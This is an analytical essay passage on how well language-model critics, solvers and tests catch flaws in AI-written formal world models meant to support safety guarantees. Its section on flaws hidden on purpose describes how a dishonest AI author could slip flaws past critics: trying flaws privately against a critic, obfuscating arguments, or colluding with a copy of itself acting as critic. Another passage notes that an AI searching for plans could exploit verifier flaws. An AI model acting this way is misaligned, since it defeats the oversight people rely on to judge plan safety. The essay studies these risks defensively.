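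In the main test, each language model wrote three versions of each of nine simple games, 135 in total. A program then checked whether each version ran, had valid probabilities and referred only to states and actions that existed, and 134 passed.

The researchers had also written a reference model for each game. Another program matched the corresponding players, states and actions, so that differences in naming did not count, and compared the two models over the first three transitions. *Coverage* is the share of the reference's structure that the AI's version reproduced, and *precision* is the share of the AI's version that the reference supports. The overall score combines them:

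F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

The mean F1 was only 0.366, and 28 of the 134 valid models matched the reference exactly. These are the averages for each language model:

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | F1 | Exact matches, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
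| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

On these games, the language models more often added structure than left it out. The reference for one game had two possible bids, and the instructions ruled out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four bids and 101 states, which had an F1 of 0.04. A planner using it would consider strategies that do not exist in the real game. The researchers ran an automated checklist of things each game model should include or avoid, and all 135 passed, so the checklist must have missed the extra bids.

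The ranking is a reason not to treat F1 as a direct measure of fidelity. Llama 3.3, from December 2024, had the most exact matches, and the much more capable Claude Opus 5 had the fewest. F1 may be higher for world models that happen to be as simple as the reference. If one modeller has a state for "river high" and another divides it into "high and rising" and "high and falling", both models may be reasonable, but their structures will not match. Ten hand-written models of even simpler situations passed all the other checks, but three did not match their references perfectly, and one of those had an F1 of 0.78. Djaffal and colleagues plan to use a comparison that treats two models as equivalent if they behave the same way, even if they divide up their states differently.

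The errors were different for more open-ended descriptions, which involved scarce resources or conflicting interests. Only 104 of the 135 formal models passed the mechanical audit. Four of the five language models mostly left things out, with coverage between 21% and 38% and precision between 77% and 86%, while Claude Opus 5 again tended to add too much. These scores are not comparable with those for the games, because the references were lists of expected features instead of complete models.

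Some valid models gave no player a choice between actions. In a sample of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each situation, only one offered such a choice. A planner cannot use a model without choices to compare what would happen if someone acted differently. Only one of the 11 included any chance events, compared with 10 of 11 by Claude Opus 5. The same description could therefore produce a model with a certain future or an uncertain one, and both would pass the audit.

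Even the same language model did not always make the same choices. The researchers sent each request three times with the setting that should minimise random variation, but all three versions matched the reference in only 4 of 45 combinations of language model and game. In a separate test, they named the country where a situation took place and found that this often changed the formal model's structure. They generated only one formal model for each condition, so some of those changes may also be random. A reviewer could still use this variation, because a difference between two versions often marks a choice that the description left open, but comparing versions would not reveal an omission common to all of them.

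The study's models were also tiny compared with those that guaranteed safe AI would need, and the comparison covered only the first three transitions. No human reviewers have yet judged which differences are mistakes, and the researchers did not test whether the differences would lead a planner to choose worse actions.

### Testing the critics

Djaffal and colleagues tested how well language models write world models, not how well they check them, so a low score does not show that a critic would miss the errors. Recognising that four bids are too many may be easier than writing the game correctly.

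Researchers have designed, but not yet run, a test of how well a language-model critic finds missing and unsupported features in formal world models. People would read the description behind each model and label possible features as required, plausible or unsupported. The researchers would then compute the critic's recall and precision against these labels. Because the labels allow for several reasonable models, the critic would not be penalized for accepting a different level of detail.

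FaithSieve offers some evidence from a similar task. A language model compared Lean translations with the original proof steps and accepted most of the unfaithful ones, even though each translation covered only a single small inference. A critic of a world model would often have only a partial description of the situation to compare it with, and a fact missing from the model might also be missing from that description.

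## Would a large, interdependent world model exceed what critics can check?

Critics alone would probably miss too many flaws in a large, interdependent world model to support a safety guarantee, but this conclusion extrapolates well beyond the evidence. It rests on three premises:

1. Critics find a smaller share of flaws as an artifact gets longer and as the flaws span more components.
2. A world model big enough to be useful would be long and would contain many flaws of high span.
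3. A few missed flaws are enough to make a safety guarantee fail.

The evidence that length hurts critics is reasonably good, although the effect has probably shrunk for the strongest models. The evidence on span is weaker, since the results by path length in *VulnGym* are based on a handful of successes. In *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026), LLMs looked for planted errors in delivery-routing problems. They reliably found errors involving simple limits, such as how much a truck can carry, but almost none involving delivery times or the length of a route. Span may be part of the reason, but the harder calculations may matter more, because checking a truck's load means adding up the goods for every stop, just as checking a route's length means adding up every leg.

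### An illustrative calculation

Errors could compound across a flaw's span in the same way as along a path. If a critic has to handle all *k* components correctly, and handles each one correctly with probability 0.9, independently, it finds the flaw with probability 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>. The 0.9 is invented, and the table shows only how quickly errors could compound:

| Span | One run | At least one of eight independent runs | One run, if the 0.9 rises to 0.99 |
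|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 65% | 82% |

Eight runs help this much only if each run misses flaws at random. Paina and colleagues found that repeated runs mostly find the same bugs. Suppose that half of the flaws of span 10 are undetectable in every run, and that each run finds each of the others 70% of the time. A single run would find 35% of the flaws on average, but eight runs would find 50% instead of 97%. If half of the flaws of span 20 were also undetectable, eight runs would find 45% of them instead of 65%.

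The other assumptions are also doubtful, and some understate critics' accuracy. If a critic tends to understand either a whole subsystem or none of it, its chances of understanding each component can't simply be multiplied together. In the extreme case, it would find 90% of flaws at every span. A critic may also notice a symptom, such as a tank with a negative water level, without following the whole chain that caused it. Critics are improving quickly, too, and the last column shows that a modest gain on each component would let them find many more high-span flaws.

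In other ways the calculation overestimates the critic, because it assumes that the critic already knows which components to read together. If a critic checked all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 components and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would file about 500 false reports before checking any of the 166 million triples.

### Contradictions and consistent errors

A flaw can even be easier to find because it involves more components. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build a simulation of an electrode that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, working from a detailed written specification. The researchers made four copies of the specification, planted one error in each, and gave each copy to Claude Opus 4.8.

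The agent found two of the errors without help. One was a reversed sign that contradicted an equation elsewhere in the specification and left the simulation without a solution. The other was a wrong unit that did not fit the formula beside it and made some values 30 times too large. The agent needed a hint to find the third error, a missing term in a conservation law, which also broke the simulation but created no contradiction in the specification that the agent could see.

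The agent never found the fourth error. The researchers had left a correction for how slowly substances diffuse through a porous material out of every equation, example and derived number. The simulation ran, conserved electric charge almost perfectly and matched the experimental data. It matched because the agent had fitted the model to those data, which pushed a reaction-speed parameter 41% below its value in every other build.

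Contradictory statements give a critic a clue that something is wrong, but reading more components doesn't help if they all repeat the same mistake. One build per error is very little data. A critic told to look for errors might also have done better than this agent, whose task was to build the simulation. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern among LLMs that compared mathematical problems with their translations into Lean. The LLMs found explicit mismatches far more reliably than subtle changes in meaning.

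### How large and how connected would the model be?

It is unclear how long a world model of an electricity grid or an epidemic would have to be, and the AI-written models that researchers have tested are small. In one of the larger examples, from *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), agents simulated a welding workshop with 13 operators, four overhead cranes and two rail carts. The model had between 87 and 402 elements, depending on how the agent organised it, and at most 512 connections.

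A model with 402 elements has 80,601 pairs, and fewer than 1% of them are directly connected. A critic could use such connections to narrow its search. If each component of a 1,000-component world model depended on five others, the critic would have about 5,000 direct dependencies to check instead of 499,500 pairs.

But a map of connections can leave out important ones. Two workstations with no connection on the map can still delay each other if they need the same crane. The workshop came from a published study in which the experts' own model had an error in a rule about when a crane was in use. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira found the error only by comparing that model with the ones the agents had built.

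Developers could also require authors to write modular world models with small, complete interfaces, which would make assume-guarantee reasoning possible. How well this works depends on what the model describes. In the electrode, the current makes the liquid more alkaline, the alkaline liquid uses up dissolved carbon dioxide, and the shortage of carbon dioxide reduces the current. An author can put each effect in its own module, but each module takes its input from another, so a checker would need one of the more elaborate assume-guarantee rules that allow circular dependence.

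### How many missed flaws are too many?

Suppose a world model contains 50 independent flaws and its critics find each one with probability 90%. On average they will miss five, and the chance that they miss none is

0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.5%.

To have a 95% chance of missing none, they would need to find each flaw with probability 99.9%.

The figure of 50 is also invented, but AI-written formal models often contain mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three LLMs on writing specifications for faulty programs, and only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), none of 20 attempts succeeded at the scale of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several servers consistent. Careful review would remove some of these errors, and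 later models may make fewer.

However, not every flaw could change the verdict on whether a plan is safe. If only 5 of the 50 could, the chance of finding all five would be 59%. A reviewer could also accept a model with known flaws that didn't affect the verdict.

Checking a large, interdependent world model would require critics to tell which flaws make a difference. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulator that predicts how quickly a data centre will answer requests to a language model. They altered one calculation in the simulator, for example so that it ignored competition for a network connection. They then found pairs of workloads for which the altered simulator recommended the same design out of four. The original simulator recommended that design for one workload in each pair but a different design for the other. A critic that always accepted or always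 rejected the altered simulator's recommendation could therefore be right about at most one workload in each pair.

Models still chose the wrong design in about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the flaw. The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, got both workloads right in 79 and 65 of 87 attempts, respectively. Each of the other 11 models did so less than half the time. Telling models to inspect the altered code first helped two older ones identify the flaw, but did not consistently improve their choice of design.

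These results are encouraging for the best critics, but each problem contained only one flaw, and the correct answers came from another simulator. Hwang and colleagues point out that several flaws could compound or cancel out. If two flaws cancel out, a critic that corrects only one could make the model less accurate.

The paired workloads also show why nobody can permanently label a flaw harmless, since the same flaw made no difference to the best design for one workload but changed it for another. Similarly, if a world model is used to approve many plans, a flaw that did not affect one plan might affect a later one. Djaffal and colleagues point out that a planner also uses the world model to compute safety measures, such as whether an action can be undone, so an invented or missing outcome changes the measure itself.

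Missed flaws are even more dangerous when an AI searches for plans. Suppose a flaw causes the verifier to approve one in every 1,000 unsafe plans. If an AI submits 1,000 different unsafe plans, the verifier has a 63% chance of approving at least one. An AI that keeps revising its plan until the verifier accepts it may exploit the flaw without intending to.

### What solvers and tests can catch

Solvers can find some cross-component flaws that critics would struggle to find by reading. *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that write formal models of existing software. A program called a model checker then searches the states each model can reach for violations of stated properties. In one case, the software notified the components that depended on a backup group when it created the group but not when it shut the group down, so they kept relying on a group that no longer existed. The project's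 tests could not have caught this because none of them ran the shutdown code.

An exhaustive search stays thorough as a model grows, but it can become too slow. A model with 100 yes-or-no variables has up to 2<sup>100</sup> states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Solvers can avoid checking these one by one, but Reid's still ran out of time on some properties of the Arm processors. A solver also cannot find a bug in behaviour that the formal model leaves out, and the simpler methods compared with Specula often left behaviour out. Once a solver finds a counterexample, someone has to repair the model. According to *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), LLMs repaired syntax errors well in models written in the language Alloy but struggled with errors of meaning.

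Well-chosen tests can expose some omissions. Suppose an AI writes a model for planning a factory's production, which should be limited by the available labour. A tester can set the available labour to zero. If the model still produces a plan that fills the orders, it must not be applying the labour limit. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) develops such tests and proves which errors each can detect. The tests work for limits that someone already knows the model should include.

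In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), tests exposed all the defects in specifications that LLMs wrote for 110 programs of moderate complexity. But it is much easier to know the right output of a short program than the right prediction about a flood that has never happened.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared several kinds of automatic check by planting 45 defects in correct factory simulations. Checking that a simulation ran without getting stuck caught 4 of them. General checks of its behaviour, such as whether items disappeared, caught 11. Comparing its results with those of a correct reference model caught 32, but a reviewer of a new world model has no correct reference, only other models that may also be wrong. At least nine defects escaped every check, though some may have had little effect on the results.

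### Critics that miss the same flaws

Using several critics helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 15 small models and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. When *N* estimates have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

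*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For 30 estimates, this comes to about 1.65.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes were also more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Both studies predate the current generation of models.

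A majority vote can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but the gap suggests that competing critics would be more useful if, instead of voting, each reported whatever it found and a person or program checked the reports. This works when a report comes with evidence, such as a counterexample that anyone can run, but less well when a critic claims that the world model has left something out.

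Rival critics can also expose each other's false alarms and weak objections, but they can't report a flaw that none of them can see. In one of the factory tasks, the instructions said that demand had doubled, but the model the agents started from already included the increase. The wording was ambiguous, and all nine attempts, by two different Claude models, doubled demand again. A reviewer who looked only for disagreement among the attempts would have missed the mistake.

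Making critics work differently can reduce the mistakes they share. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has LLMs write the same specification in two purpose-built languages and compares the results. The languages have to be similar enough to compare, but different enough that the same mistake does not appear in both. Critics could also start from different evidence, with one reading the world model and another seeing only the records and documents the author based it on.

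### Flaws hidden on purpose

The calculations so far treat flaws as accidents. A human or AI author that wants to hide a flaw can choose one that critics tend to miss, so a critic's average recall is a poor guide to how well it would catch deliberate flaws.

The problem is worse if the author can try out the critic in private. Suppose the critic catches each hidden flaw with probability 90%, independently. If the author tries 20 different flaws, the chance that at least one gets through is

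1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%.

The author then submits only the version that passed. Rerunning the same critic several times may not help much, because the author has selected a flaw that the critic tends to miss. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT used a mild form of this method when they checked that an existing critic sometimes missed each bug.

A dishonest author could use an obfuscated argument, whose faulty step nobody can locate. It could also make the same error throughout the model, as with the missing diffusion correction, or leave out a danger. If the author and the critic are copies of the same AI, the critic may recognise the flaw and decide not to report it.

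A solver is harder to deceive about the properties it checks, because it finds violations in the formal model whether they are accidental or deliberate. A dishonest author would have to hide the flaw in the assumptions, the wording of the properties or what the model leaves out, so reviewers could concentrate on those. It would also help to keep some critics and tests secret and to limit how many versions an author can submit.

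Reviewers could also have others rebuild the world model independently and compare the two. If the rebuild starts from the author's specification, it will reproduce any error there. Six agents working without human help built almost identical simulations from Castro and colleagues' finished specification, but the simulations could have matched just as closely if the specification had been wrong.

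### The missing experiment

A direct test would plant flaws with known spans in formal models of the same length. Each model could describe an industrial site with 64 components, including generators and the machines they power. In the flawed models, one generator can supply 100 kilowatts but has to supply 105:

| Span | Components needed to see the flaw | Power each machine needs | Recall predicted by 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> |
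|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A generator whose own entry promises 105 kW | – | 90% |
| 2 | The generator and one machine | 105 kW | 81% |
| 4 | The generator and three machines | 35 kW | 66% |
| 8 | The generator and seven machines | 15 kW | 43% |

The shortfall is always 5 kilowatts. If a flaw involves machines, a reader who overlooks any one of them will see no shortfall, so the span is exact. A program could generate thousands of these models and place the relevant components at random. To measure false alarms, it could also generate matching models without a flaw, in which the machines need only 95 kilowatts. If recall stayed close to 90% at a span of eight, the illustrative calculation would be wrong.

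To measure the effect of length, researchers would keep the span at four and add unrelated equipment until the model had 256 components, then 1,024. As in the proposed test with the note-deletion program, they would tell some critics where to look and ask others to find any flaw. Some critics would have only the text, while others could also use a dependency graph and a solver. Distinguishing 80% recall from 70% would take about 300 flaws per condition.

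A solver would find an overloaded generator immediately, so the experiment would also need flaws in how the formal model represents the site, such as omitting a backup generator that the site's description mentions. The researchers should record whether each flaw changes a safety verdict. They should also test several AI models, each more than once, to see which flaws all the models miss.

The closest published studies cover parts of this design. Castro and colleagues planted only four errors in the specification of a physical model and did not vary the specification's length. The tests on delivery routes varied the number of errors, the size of the problem and the type of limit, but the type of limit is only a rough guide to span. Hwang and colleagues tested one flaw at a time to see whether it changed the right decision. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira planted many more defects, but to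 test automatic checks rather than AI critics.
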